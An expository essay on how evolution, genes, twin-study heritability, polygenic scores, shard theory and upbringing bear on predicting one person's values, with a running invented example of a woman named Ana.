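### Growing up together and aversion to sibling incest

Evolutionary theory has made some detailed, correct predictions about moral attitudes. One of the best-known cases concerns siblings. Children of close relatives tend to be less healthy, partly because they are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant. Selection should therefore have favoured people who avoided having children with close relatives. But people can't directly perceive how closely related they are to someone else.

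In 1891 Edvard Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together become sexually uninterested in each other. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf later found evidence for this in records of Chinese and Taiwanese families who adopted a girl to be their son's future wife. Couples who had grown up together divorced more often and had fewer children.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, tested the idea in more ordinary families. They asked 186 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to rank 19 acts by how morally wrong they were. The acts included sex and marriage between a brother and sister, smoking marijuana, and a husband killing his wife. The students judged only other people's acts, because they might not have been honest about their own inclinations. Students who had lived with an opposite-sex sibling ranked sibling incest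 about two places higher than those who had one but had never lived with them.

Among the 112 students in the main analysis who had an opposite-sex sibling, those who had lived with such siblings for more years before age 18 tended to rank sibling incest as worse, with a correlation of 0.29. For years spent living with same-sex siblings, the correlation was only 0.01. This is evidence against the explanation that traditional families stay together longer and teach stricter morals, because that would affect both correlations.

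The same researchers developed the theory further in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007) and tested it on over 600 people. They proposed that people unconsciously use at least two cues to estimate how closely related they are to a sibling. Older children can see their mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is their sibling. Younger children can't have seen their mother care for an older sibling as a newborn, so they rely on how long the two of them live together. As predicted, years together correlated with helping a sibling, disgust at the thought of sex with them and moral opposition to sibling incest, but only among people who had not seen their mother care for that sibling as a newborn.

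The table shows how well each cue predicted two of the outcomes, both by itself and with the other predictor held constant.

| Outcome | Predictor | Correlation | Other predictor held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of sibling incest (2003, 112 people) | Years living together | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | Genetic relatedness | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Altruism towards a younger sibling (2007, 128 pairs) | Saw mother care for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
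| | Years living together | 0.24 | 0.04 |

In the 2003 data, genetic relatedness does not appear to help predict the moral ranking once the number of years together is known. Shared genes explain why the aversion evolved, but the mechanism that produces it seems to respond to years together, which usually accompany shared genes.

Step-siblings and adoptive siblings make it possible to separate the effect of living together from that of genetic relatedness. For the 13 students whose opposite-sex siblings were all unrelated to them, the correlation between years together and the moral ranking was 0.61. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also reports that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does. In this case, evolutionary theory helped researchers find a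 likely proximate cause and a situation in which that cause misfires. The forum proposal rests on the hope that the theory will do the same for human values in general.

The prediction depended on the assumption that ancestral children usually lived with their siblings. Lieberman and colleagues could not test this directly, so they checked whether it holds today. Across 157 pairs of opposite-sex siblings, years of living together correlated with relatedness at 0.71. This shows that living together still indicates relatedness in the families of Californian students, but it is only indirect evidence about hunter-gatherers.

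Feeling an aversion also differs from condemning other people. The 2007 paper treats moral opposition to other people's incest as a by-product of the personal aversion. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas objects that an aversion to people one grew up with is not yet an idea about relatives, and that a personal aversion is not yet a moral rule. He concludes that biology constrains the cultural evolution of morality less tightly than some evolutionary psychologists believe. The correlations suggest that the aversion affects moral judgement, but they are too small for it to explain the taboo by itself.

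Later studies support the general theory better than its details. Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012), in *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, studied 663 people and found that aversion to inbreeding depended on how much an inbred child would harm the participant's genetic interests, even when the participant was not one of the parents. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* reports that choices in a large population sample also closely followed evolutionary predictions, but it leaves open whether cultural norms were responsible.

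However, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports nearly the opposite of the 2003 result for siblings. In a small sample, years spent with a same-sex sibling affected disgust and moral judgement, but years with an opposite-sex sibling did not. One possible explanation in the paper is that a sister would risk more than a brother if incest led to a child. This explanation is also evolutionary, so the theory can fit either result unless researchers commit to one in advance. The more specific prediction that women avoid inbreeding more when ovulating also failed, in *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle* (Holzleitner, Driebe and colleagues, 2022).

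Researchers also disagree about which years of childhood matter. Wolf found the clearest effect when children began living together in the first three years of life. In the 2003 study, years of living together after age ten made a difference for men, but not for women. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* proposes that the aversion should be stronger between siblings born less than three years apart, because they interact more intensely when very young.

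The theory makes unusually specific predictions about which people will have a stronger aversion and why, but these reveal little about any one person. When Lieberman and colleagues considered all their variables at once in 2003, years together was the only significant predictor and explained 11% of the variation in moral rankings. For two normally distributed variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits, so a correlation of 0.29 corresponds to about 0.06 bits. In the invented example, one answer from Ana about her own priorities carried 0.28 bits. The aversion also doesn't prevent all sibling incest. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* notes that siblings are more common perpetrators of child sexual abuse within families than fathers or stepfathers.

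### Moral approval of cooperation in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a much broader prediction. They argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation that recur in human life. Using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, they identified seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

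- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting other people's property

They predicted that people in every society would consider all seven morally good.

To test this, they collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources describing 60 societies around the world. A trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived in each society for more than a year. Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it showed approval or disapproval of any of the seven behaviours. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

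After resolving their disagreements, the coders had 962 observations, of which 961 showed approval. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed approval of respecting property.

Before discussion, the coders agreed only moderately. Their kappa score, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 overall and 0.14 for dividing disputed resources. The second score was low mainly because the third coder had included sharing in general. These disagreements matter little for the main result, because they were only about whether a paragraph expressed a moral judgement of the behaviour, never about whether that judgement was positive or negative.

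The coding rules are a bigger concern. Any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, which probably increased the number of positive observations. Curry and colleagues also found evidence about an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society. Their theory allows people to condemn cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves work together loyally to rob a bank, and this makes exceptions easier to explain away. Even so, if many societies condemned bravery or helping relatives, a search this large should have found more than one negative observation.

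The study provides much better evidence that approval of these behaviours is widespread than that the approval evolved biologically. Societies that face the same problems could have invented similar rules, and the theory explicitly includes cultural solutions. Approval also doesn't show why a person cooperates, since someone may help relatives out of love or out of concern for their reputation.

Curry and colleagues' examples of helping family include caring for a frail relative, so their findings suggest that people around Ana would approve if she stayed near her father. But the findings don't show how much weight she or anyone else would give to helping family when it conflicts with something else. The researchers found 18 other passages in which the seven values conflicted, and in half of these the conflict was between helping family and helping the group. They did not count these 18 passages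 as disapproval because the passages presented the values as conflicting and neither as bad.

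## From a genome to one person's values

Ana and her neighbour share the results of human evolution, but Ana's genome is her own. It is the earliest link in the causal chain that could help someone predict how her priorities differ from other people's. How much it helps depends partly on how genes affect values.

### Genes and learned concepts

In July 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that genes can't directly make people value or fear most of the things they care about. His main example is the fear of death, and the argument has four steps:

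1. Nobody is born with a concept of death. Children learn it.
2. The brain cells that come to represent the concept differ from person to person, and the genome does not fix in advance which cells they will be.
3. An inborn circuit that frightened people whenever they thought about death would need a connection to those particular cells.
4. Genes therefore can't build such a circuit, and any fear of death must come from simpler machinery that genes can build.

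By the same reasoning, genes can't build a circuit that responds whenever Ana thinks about her family, suspects that someone is cheating her, or feels that someone outranks her. Turner accepts that genes shape the whole brain indirectly, much as engineers shape a neural network by choosing its training method and data. But engineers who want an AI system to value trees can't write a program before training that will find the system's concept of a tree, because they don't know where or how the network will store it.

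The nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places, so Turner thinks genes could build a detector for cute faces and connect it to the brain's reward system. If so, genes could produce a delight in big eyes and round cheeks much more directly than a love of one's own children as such. That is some reason to expect people to delight in cute features, including those of puppies, which evolutionary history alone could not establish.

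Perhaps most people store the concept of a person in about the same place relative to other concepts, and an inborn circuit connects to that place. Turner answers that people blind from birth use large areas of the brain differently, so the circuit would miss its target in them and they would lack any concern for others that depended on it. He first put the chance that evolution had found some other way to make this connection at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%. These are personal estimates, and nobody has a good way to check them.

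A commenter objected that genes don't need a concept to have a fixed location in the brain if they can pick it out by example. A simple inborn detector responds to rough signs of the target during a critical period. The brain learns a more detailed concept that fits those examples, and this concept gradually replaces the detector. Imprinting works roughly like this. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother, and soon follows her in particular.

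The objection undermines the third step, since a connection can form through learning, but it weakens the conclusion less. The duckling still inherits a crude cue, and its attachment depends on what was in front of it when it hatched. The aversion to sibling incest looks similar, because it seems to respond to years of living together rather than to relatedness itself.

Another commenter pointed to signals from inside the body. Animals regulated hunger and avoided danger long before they had large brains, so genes could connect the newer learning circuits to these older systems. Turner agreed with much of this, but he didn't see how it would make a love of family any easier to specify.

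### Drives that steer learning

Turner and his co-author Quintin Pope drew heavily on the work of Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, who has a more detailed account of what genes do instead. Byrnes thinks that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns its contents from scratch, while inborn circuits elsewhere steer the learning by determining which experiences feel rewarding or unpleasant. He compares this loosely to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict and pursue whatever earns it a reward.

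Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and 5,000 other things. There isn't a separate gene for each of these. Genes that affect taste probably contribute to liking the chocolate, and other genes may contribute to a sense of beauty that the river satisfies. If the person's first kiss was by the river, they probably like it a bit more. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate drives would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

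He supports this by comparing roughly 25,000 genes with about 100 trillion connections between brain cells. The genome is too small to list the connections one by one, but a short program can still produce a large and orderly structure. The psychologist Miller adds that genes can rely on regularities in the world, such as gravity, without specifying them. So the numbers alone don't show how closely genes constrain values.

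People can inherit a lot even if the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes thinks that the cortex's large-scale wiring is mostly innate and biases certain areas of it towards learning certain kinds of pattern. He also thinks that people's drives change as the body matures, such as at puberty.

### Miller's reply

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made two criticisms of Turner and Pope's argument in October 2022. The first was that it would also imply that genes can't build spines or retinas, since no mechanism copies the finished design of either back into the genome. Genes build both because variants that happen to build slightly better ones spread. Variants that produce a fear of death could spread in the same way, even if we understand little about the steps between the genes and the fear.

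The analogy is weak where it matters, because people form the concept of death by learning about the world, and a spine develops without such learning. Turner agreed that selection has made people behave in ways that keep them alive, but he doubted that it had built a circuit that fires only when someone is thinking about death. Miller cared much less about this distinction, because researchers in his field study what a trait achieves and usually leave the circuitry to others.

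Miller's other argument is more important for predicting one person's values. He argued that if genes supplied only a few simple drives that all humans share, differences in values would come from family and culture, but to a large extent they don't. Researchers have found genetic influence on nearly every psychological trait they can measure reliably, including political, religious and moral attitudes. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in over 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49.

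But drives can be universal and still vary in strength. Pope replied that he had always assumed genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included, and that the theory concerns how they do so. Byrnes added that people with similar drives would tend to end up living similar lives, but that this takes time. A girl whose drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt them if she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any, but she probably will hear them as an adult. This would explain why the heritability of some traits rises with age, which Miller had presented as a problem for the theory. Byrnes admits that he has no idea what kind of drive would make someone authoritarian.

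Genes can affect values without acting on motivation. Suppose employers prefer to promote tall people, and people who get promoted come to care more about their careers. Genes for height would then make career ambition partly heritable. So we can't tell from heritability whether genes encode values directly, steer learning through drives, or work through something as remote as height. Miller is right that values are heritable, but this doesn't refute Turner's argument.

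### What heritability means

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how far genes fix the trait. Humans grow two feet because of their genes, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because nearly everyone with fewer has lost one through an accident or illness. Care for one's children could likewise depend heavily on genes and be barely heritable, if almost everyone has it.

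Heritability also changes with circumstances. If every child in a country starts getting enough to eat, differences in diet stop contributing to differences in height, and the heritability of height rises even though nobody's genes have changed. A heritability of 40% for some value would not mean that 40% of Ana's commitment to it came from her genes, or that she would have trouble changing it.

Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing two kinds of twins. Identical twins have practically the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variation. Both kinds normally grow up in one home at the same time. The method divides the differences between people into a genetic part A, a part C due to the environment that twins share, and a part E due to everything else, including errors of measurement. The expected correlations between twins are

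$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

The two correlations give A = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal). If identical twins correlate at 0.40 on some value and fraternal twins at 0.25, then A is 0.30, C is 0.10 and E is 0.60.

### Twin studies of values

Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins, including 62 identical pairs. Each child sorted 20 cartoon pictures, with captions such as "to help others" and "to be rich and powerful", by how important they were in the child's life. Different experimenters tested the twins in each pair separately. The researchers grouped the answers into the four broad types of value in Schwartz's theory. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) is the opposite of self-transcendence (concern for other people), and conservation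 (security and conformity) is the opposite of openness to change.

The table gives the correlations between twins and two estimates of heritability, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The full model includes all three parts, A, C and E. The simpler model leaves out whichever part did not seem necessary to fit the data.

| Type of value | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability, full model | Heritability, simpler model |
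|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 0.45 | 0.28 | 33% (0–61) | 47% (29–61) |
| Self-transcendence | 0.31 | 0.15 | 29% (0–48) | 29% (7–48) |
| Conservation | 0.37 | 0.15 | 31% (0–48) | 31% (11–48) |
| Openness to change | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0% (0–40) | none |

Uzefovsky and colleagues give the figures from the simpler model, which leaves out the shared environment, as their main results. For self-enhancement, this omission raised the heritability estimate from 33% to 47%, because the model then had to attribute all the resemblance between twins to genes. In the full model, every interval includes zero. The study shows that identical twins resemble each other in their values, but it has too few twins to estimate with much confidence how much of that resemblance is due to genes.

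Another result from the same children is a reason for caution about the estimates of zero. Children from religious families rated conservation higher than those from secular or traditional families, at 3.35 against 3.13 on a five-point scale. Twins share their family's religion, so the shared environment should have some effect on conservation, yet the model estimated that effect at 0%, with an interval reaching 32%. Religious parents might pass on the difference genetically, but it is at least as likely that the sample was too small to detect a modest effect of upbringing.

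Knafo and Spinath had earlier studied twins aged 7 to 11. Uzefovsky and colleagues report that this study found heritabilities of 28% to 55% for Schwartz's two main dimensions and no sign that the shared environment had an effect. Knafo and Spinath did find a genetic influence on the dimension running from openness to conservation. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that seven-year-olds have too little freedom for genetic differences in openness to show, which fits Byrnes's account, but chance would explain the discrepancy just as well.

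*A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality* (Schermer, Vernon and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2008 study of adults by Schermer and others that used all ten of Schwartz's values. Nine had heritabilities between 10.8% and 38%. For the tenth, achievement, the best model included only environmental effects. But in a 1992 study of twins raised apart, achievement as a work value had a heritability of 56%, the highest of the six values tested. Self-enhancement, which includes achievement, also had the highest heritability in the Israeli children. There is no stable ranking of values by heritability yet.

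In their own 2011 study, Schermer and colleagues asked people to rank two lists of 18 values and combined the rankings into seven scales, whose heritabilities ranged from 36% to 63%. The genetic analysis used only 93 identical and 50 fraternal twin pairs. On the scale for prosocial values, such as being forgiving, identical twins correlated at 0.68 and fraternal twins at 0.06. The formula above would give a heritability of 124%, which is impossible. Either the small sample distorted the correlations by chance, or identical twins resemble each other for reasons the simple model omits.

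*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all the twin studies of values published by then. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies, and the statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The greater similarity of identical twins is therefore well supported, but the range is probably too high, because in a small study only a large estimate can reach significance.

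### The identical-twin ceiling

Twin studies also show a limit on how well anyone could predict a value from genes and a shared upbringing, even with perfect knowledge of both. Suppose identical twins' scores on a measured value correlate at 0.40. Each twin's score is the sum of S, which comes from whatever the twins have in common, and U, which comes from everything else and is unrelated between them. The correlation between the twins' scores equals the fraction of the variance that comes from S, which here is 40%.

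S is the best possible predictor based on what the twins share. Its correlation with the measured score is the square root of 0.40, or about 0.63. This is higher than the correlation between the twins because one twin's score contains that twin's own U as well as S, and U is useless for predicting the other's score.

A correlation of 0.63 leaves 60% of the variance in scores unexplained. If the predictor and the scores are normally distributed, a predictor with correlation r correctly classifies someone as above or below average with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. At r = 0.63, it is right 72% of the time, which provides 0.14 bits about which half of the population someone is in. In the invented example, one answer from Ana was right 80% of the time and provided 0.28 bits.

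The ceiling varies with the value and the measure:

| Study | Identical-twin correlation | Ceiling | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli children, four types of value | 0.19–0.45 | 0.44–0.67 | 64–73% |
| Canadian sample, seven scales | 0.37–0.68 | 0.61–0.82 | 71–81% |
| Australian adults, conservatism | 0.60–0.64 | 0.77–0.80 | 78–80% |

The conservatism figures come from a study that *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites. They are higher than most of the figures for Schwartz's values, so someone could in principle predict Ana's politics from her genes and upbringing better than they could predict most of her personal values.

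Part of the unexplained 60% is measurement error. People don't always give the same answers when asked again, and no predictor could anticipate random changes. If only 70% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences, identical twins would correlate at 0.57 on the lasting value, and the ceiling for predicting it would rise from 0.63 to 0.76. The ceiling also covers only the parts of an upbringing that twins share, so a biographer who knew about experiences unique to Ana could do better.

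### What polygenic scores can predict

A polygenic score for Ana would draw on a genome-wide association study, in which researchers test many genetic variants in a large number of people to find those that are more common in people who score higher on a trait. Most of these studies cover only common variants, so even a perfect score based on them would miss some genetic effects. According to the review *Personality Genomics*, common variants account for about 5% to 15% of the differences between people in reliably measured personality traits, with a median of 10%. At that median, a perfect score would correlate with the trait at about 0.32, half the ceiling in the example, and would put someone in the correct half of the population 60% of the time. Real scores do worse because researchers have to estimate each variant's tiny effect from a limited sample.

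Samples have grown very large. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (*Nature*, September 2026) studies the five main personality traits in 46 cohorts totaling between 611,037 and 1.14 million participants. More data brings scores closer to the limit set by common variants but doesn't raise that limit.

Researchers have studied values themselves much less. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, used a polygenic score for neuroticism, the tendency to feel worried and upset. The score's association with Schwartz's values rose and fell smoothly around the circle in which he arranges them, as his theory predicts for anything related to values. This is good evidence that some genetic differences are associated with both personality and values. But a score built for neuroticism is an indirect way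 to learn about a person's values. Dawes and Weinschenk (2020), in *On the genetic basis of political orientation*, put the heritability of political attitudes at about 40% in twin and related studies and described the genome-wide studies as preliminary.

Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) note that polygenic scores predict cognitive and educational traits better than any other behavioural traits, so cognitive ability is a more favourable case than values. The score in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* explains 16.4% of the variation in performance on a reasoning test, a correlation of about 0.41. A score that predicted benevolence equally well would put Ana in the correct half of the population 63% of the time. Such a score is unlikely soon, because it would be more accurate than even a perfect common-variant score for most personality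 traits.

Some of a score's accuracy may come from the family environment rather than the variants themselves. Parents who pass on variants associated with education also tend to provide homes with more books and money. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* therefore distinguishes between predicting differences among siblings, among families and in the whole population. Each child inherits a random selection of each parent's variants, so the home that siblings share can't explain why those with different scores also differ in the trait.

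For cognitive ability, about 88% of the score's effect remained when the researchers compared 4,642 pairs of siblings. The evidence on political behaviour is less clear. Dawes, Okbay and colleagues (2021), in *A polygenic score for educational attainment partially predicts voter turnout*, found that education-linked genes affected voting within families. But in second-order elections, where less is at stake, they also found signs that parents' genes affected their children's voting through the home. Edwards found that siblings with higher genetic scores for intelligence and education tend to be more liberal, but he warns in PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* that the variants may affect political beliefs by some route other than intelligence.

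For prediction alone, it does not matter whether a score works through the genes or through the home, unless the person using it already knows Ana's family. A score whose success came mostly from differences between families would add little to that knowledge, and would be nearly useless for judging whether Ana or a brother would be more willing to move back for their father.

A genetic score can also mislead when its meaning depends on a person's history. Ahlskog studied how a genetic index for cognitive performance affects economic views and found an average effect of practically zero. According to PsyPost's *How childhood class alters the genetic pathways of political ideology*, this was because a higher index made people from poorer families more left-wing and people from affluent families more right-wing. The index alone reveals almost nothing about a person's economic views, but it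 is somewhat informative when combined with their childhood class.

### The dispute over missing heritability

Estimates of heritability from DNA are usually lower, and often much lower, than those from twins, a gap geneticists call "missing heritability". According to *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, genome-wide studies put the heritability of height at 45%, compared with 70–80% in twin studies. For behavioural problems, the figures are 6% and 58%. *The genetic and environmental composition of socioeconomic status in Norway* reports a similar gap for education, income and other indicators of social position, with average heritabilities of 32% from family trees and 15% from the genomes of unrelated people.

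One explanation for the gap between genome-wide and twin estimates of heritability is that most genome-wide studies miss rare variants. Sequencing the whole genome should find them, and for height it nearly closes the gap. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* compares a heritability of about 0.7 from whole genomes with about 0.8 from twins. For body mass index, though, whole genomes give about 0.3 and twins about 0.7. The paper suggests that combinations of genes have large effects on body mass index that differ from the sum of each gene's separate effect. Identical twins share all of these combinations and fraternal twins share far fewer. A standard polygenic score can't capture the effects of these combinations.

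The other main explanation is that twin studies overestimate heritability. Parents, friends and the twins themselves may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and the method would count the resulting similarity as genetic. It would also count interactions like the one Ahlskog found as genetic, since twins share both their genes and their childhood class. Culture that parents pass on to their children is also hard to distinguish from genes. In 1979 Cloninger, Rice and Reich analysed American IQ data from twins, adopted children, parents and spouses together. The twin data alone gave a heritability of 0.56, whereas the full dataset gave a heritability of 0.33 and a cultural contribution of 0.27.

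Newer methods also include relatives other than twins, but the results depend on the assumptions. In one German family dataset, the heritability of education was 34% by the ordinary twin method. With parents and siblings included, it was 51% assuming people choose spouses for their education, and 36% assuming they choose them from similar social circles. Both versions fitted the data equally well. In Norway, a richer model lowered the estimate from 50% to about 40%.

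Few researchers have applied such methods to values, where the problem could easily be worse because parents deliberately try to pass their values on. A reasonable reading is that genes account for some of the differences in most values and that the twin figures are closer to upper limits than to best estimates. The ceiling of 0.63 is unaffected by the dispute, since it depends on how alike identical twins are, whatever the reason. But the dispute does affect how close a prediction from the genome could get to that ceiling without information about the person's upbringing. If 30 of the 40 percentage points were genetic, a perfect reading of the genome would correlate with the value at 0.55, or at 0.32 if only 10 were.

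### Miller's forecast

Miller expects AI systems to use genetic data to work out what people value. In his 2022 criticism, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would have their genomes sequenced within a decade or two. AI companies could ask for the data in their terms and conditions or offer discounts for it. Advanced systems would then typically have the complete genomes of the people they deal with most often, and would use them to predict each person's values.

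The data may well become available, but the predictions, which Miller claims only would work "to some degree", look likely to be weak. Evidence from personality suggests that even a perfect score based on common variants would predict the answer to a question correctly about 60% of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss. Whole genomes could improve on this if rare variants matter as much for values as for height, but the ceiling from twin studies would still apply.

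A profile of general values would also not settle most decisions. If Ana scored high on both benevolence and achievement, her profile would describe the conflict she already faces without resolving it.

Miller also suggests starting from the known values of a person's relatives, which needs no DNA. An identical twin would be quite informative, but few people have one. Fraternal twins' values in the Israeli study correlated at between 0.15 and 0.28, so if one twin was above average on some value, guessing that the other was too would be right 55% to 59% of the time. A perfect common-variant score for a typical personality trait would have close to the same accuracy, but researchers could already ask a brother or sister today.

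Genes may also be less useful for predicting how a person's values change than where they start. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* describes a study in which genetic differences were related to twins' initial political leanings, but the researchers found no evidence that those differences contributed to later changes. A profile computed from Ana's genome would be the same before and after her mother fell ill.

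## From upbringing and life events to one person's values

To predict how her mother's illness affected Ana's priorities, we need a theory of how experience changes what people value. Turner and Pope proposed one, shard theory, in 2022. It builds on their view that genes supply only simple drives, and tries to explain how people get from those drives to caring about a father or a career.

### Shard theory

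*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates the brain's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Similar thoughts come more easily the next time the friend is around. With enough repetition, this produces what Turner and Pope call a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts.

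Several shards can be active at once, and Turner and Pope describe them as bidding for and against plans. When Ana's father phones while she is finishing a piece of work, the call activates some shards and the half-written page activates others. If the theory is right, her priorities could depend partly on where she is when she decides. She might lean towards the job when she is at her desk and towards staying when she is in her father's kitchen, without having changed her mind.

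Shard theory uses the word "value" broadly. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* repeats Turner and Pope's example of a baby who likes juice and gradually learns to grab the pouch, look for it and work out where it might be. Most people would call that a desire. When asked on the podcast AXRP what separates values from everything else that shapes a person's plans, Pope mainly pointed to other people's approval and whether the person would want to keep the tendency. For example, someone may want to remain a good person but not mind taking a pill that makes a different programming language their best one.

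According to the same comparison with psychology and neuroscience, shard theory resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning, such as a person's existing beliefs. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) differs more sharply from shard theory, proposing that values are mainly concepts people pick up from language by association, without needing a reward, and that rewards then help connect these concepts to behaviour. Ana could have learned what a good daughter is from hearing her aunts talk, years before she looked after anyone. A biographer who believed this would want to know what people said around her as a child, whereas one who believed shard theory would look for the moments that felt good. Both accounts are speculative, and neither offers a way to calculate how strongly a given childhood would make someone hold a given value.

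### Why a list of events is not enough

If acting on a priority makes a person more likely to act on it again, small early differences can grow. We can illustrate this with Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one white ball, for putting family first, and one black ball, for putting a career first. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each draw represents a time Ana acts on one of the priorities, and the extra ball represents her increased likelihood of acting on it again.

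The share of white balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. If a thousand women started with identical urns and followed the same rules, their shares would end up spread evenly over that range, and each woman's share would then stay close to where it had settled.

Early events matter much more than later ones in this model. If circumstances force the first ball to be white, white ends up in the majority 75% of the time instead of 50%. If the first nine draws are left to chance and circumstances force the tenth to be white, white ends up in the majority only 55% of the time. The model probably exaggerates the importance of early events, because real reinforcement can fade and a single later event, such as a parent's death, may have the effect of many balls.

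Someone who knew the colour of every ball could count them and ignore the order, but a biographer doesn't know the colours. "Nursed her mother for a year" is on the list, but which of Ana's values it strengthened depends on what she was thinking when she felt better. Suppose the best part of each day was the hour after her mother fell asleep, when Ana sat down with her old physics notes. Shard theory would then predict that the year strengthened her love of physics, possibly more than her devotion to her family. If she hadn't discovered physics until she was 25, she would have had no notes to sit down with, and the same year could have had a different effect. So two people whose lists contain the same events in a different order can end up with different priorities.

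### What parents pass on

Children resemble their parents in their values, which could be because parents teach them, pass on genes, or both. Studies of twins alone can't separate the two explanations, because twins who grow up together have the same parents. For *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath therefore collected ratings of eight values from parents as well as twins. The participants were 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. Everyone read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be very successful, and rated how similar each person was to them.

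For the value of achievement, the best-fitting model implies that shared genes alone would produce a parent-child correlation of about 0.19. The actual correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18, so none of the resemblance is left to attribute to the parents' example. Across all eight values, the environment that parents provided accounted for at most 4% of the differences between children.

| Value | Parents' influence | Other influences twins share | Non-shared environment | Non-shared, corrected for error |
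|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1% | 0% | 57% | 41% |
| Achievement | 0% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Power | 3% | 13% | 58% | 41% |
| Security | 4% | 11% | 85% | 77% |
| Average of all eight | 1% | 7% | 65% | 50% |

Genes, and their overlap with the home that parents provide, account for whatever the first three columns leave over.

Parents' own ratings are therefore a poor guide to their children's. The highest parent-child correlation on any of the eight values was 0.23, for fathers and sons on self-direction. By the formula for twins, guessing that a son is on the same side of the average as his father would be right 57% of the time.

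Parents may still influence their children's values in ways this method misses. If nearly all parents teach their children that kindness matters more than power, this raises the average for kindness without creating differences between families, and the method measures only differences. Both generations did rate benevolence high and power lowest. Parents may also want their children to have values that they don't hold themselves. Kandler and colleagues cite a study in which parents of adolescents made this distinction. A father who regrets how hard he worked might teach his daughter to put people first. His success would look like a failure to pass on his values, because Kandler and colleagues compared children's values with what their parents valued for themselves.

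Two siblings can also interpret the same upbringing differently. If Ana admired her mother for working long hours and Ana's brother resented her for it, their mother influenced both of them, but the model would count that influence as non-shared. The twins were also young and still living at home, so the results might be different for adults. The study is good evidence against the idea that children mostly copy their parents' priorities, but much weaker evidence about upbringing in general.

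### The non-shared environment

The figure for "non-shared environment" is E, the part left over in the twin method. As the name suggests, some of it may come from experiences the twins didn't share, such as having different friends, teachers, illnesses and love affairs. But researchers don't measure any of these to arrive at the figure, and E also includes chance events during development and measurement error.

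Measurement error made up a large part of the non-shared share in the German study. For benevolence, correcting for error reduced that share from 57% to 41%. The correction was probably too small. Kandler and colleagues estimated error from how closely answers to different questions about the same value agreed, but a bad mood could shift all of a child's answers together, and their method would not count that as error.

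Even after the correction, the non-shared environment accounts for about half of the differences between people in a typical value. A biographer would hope to explain this half, but could do so only to the extent that it comes from events someone could have noticed.

An experiment on fish is a reason for pessimism about inferring a person's values from their upbringing. The Amazon molly reproduces by cloning, so a mother's offspring are genetically identical. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, isolated young fish directly after birth and raised them in tanks as similar as possible. Individual fish still differed consistently in their behaviour, which the researchers had not expected. Giving fish more contact with others as they grew up did not noticeably change how much they differed.

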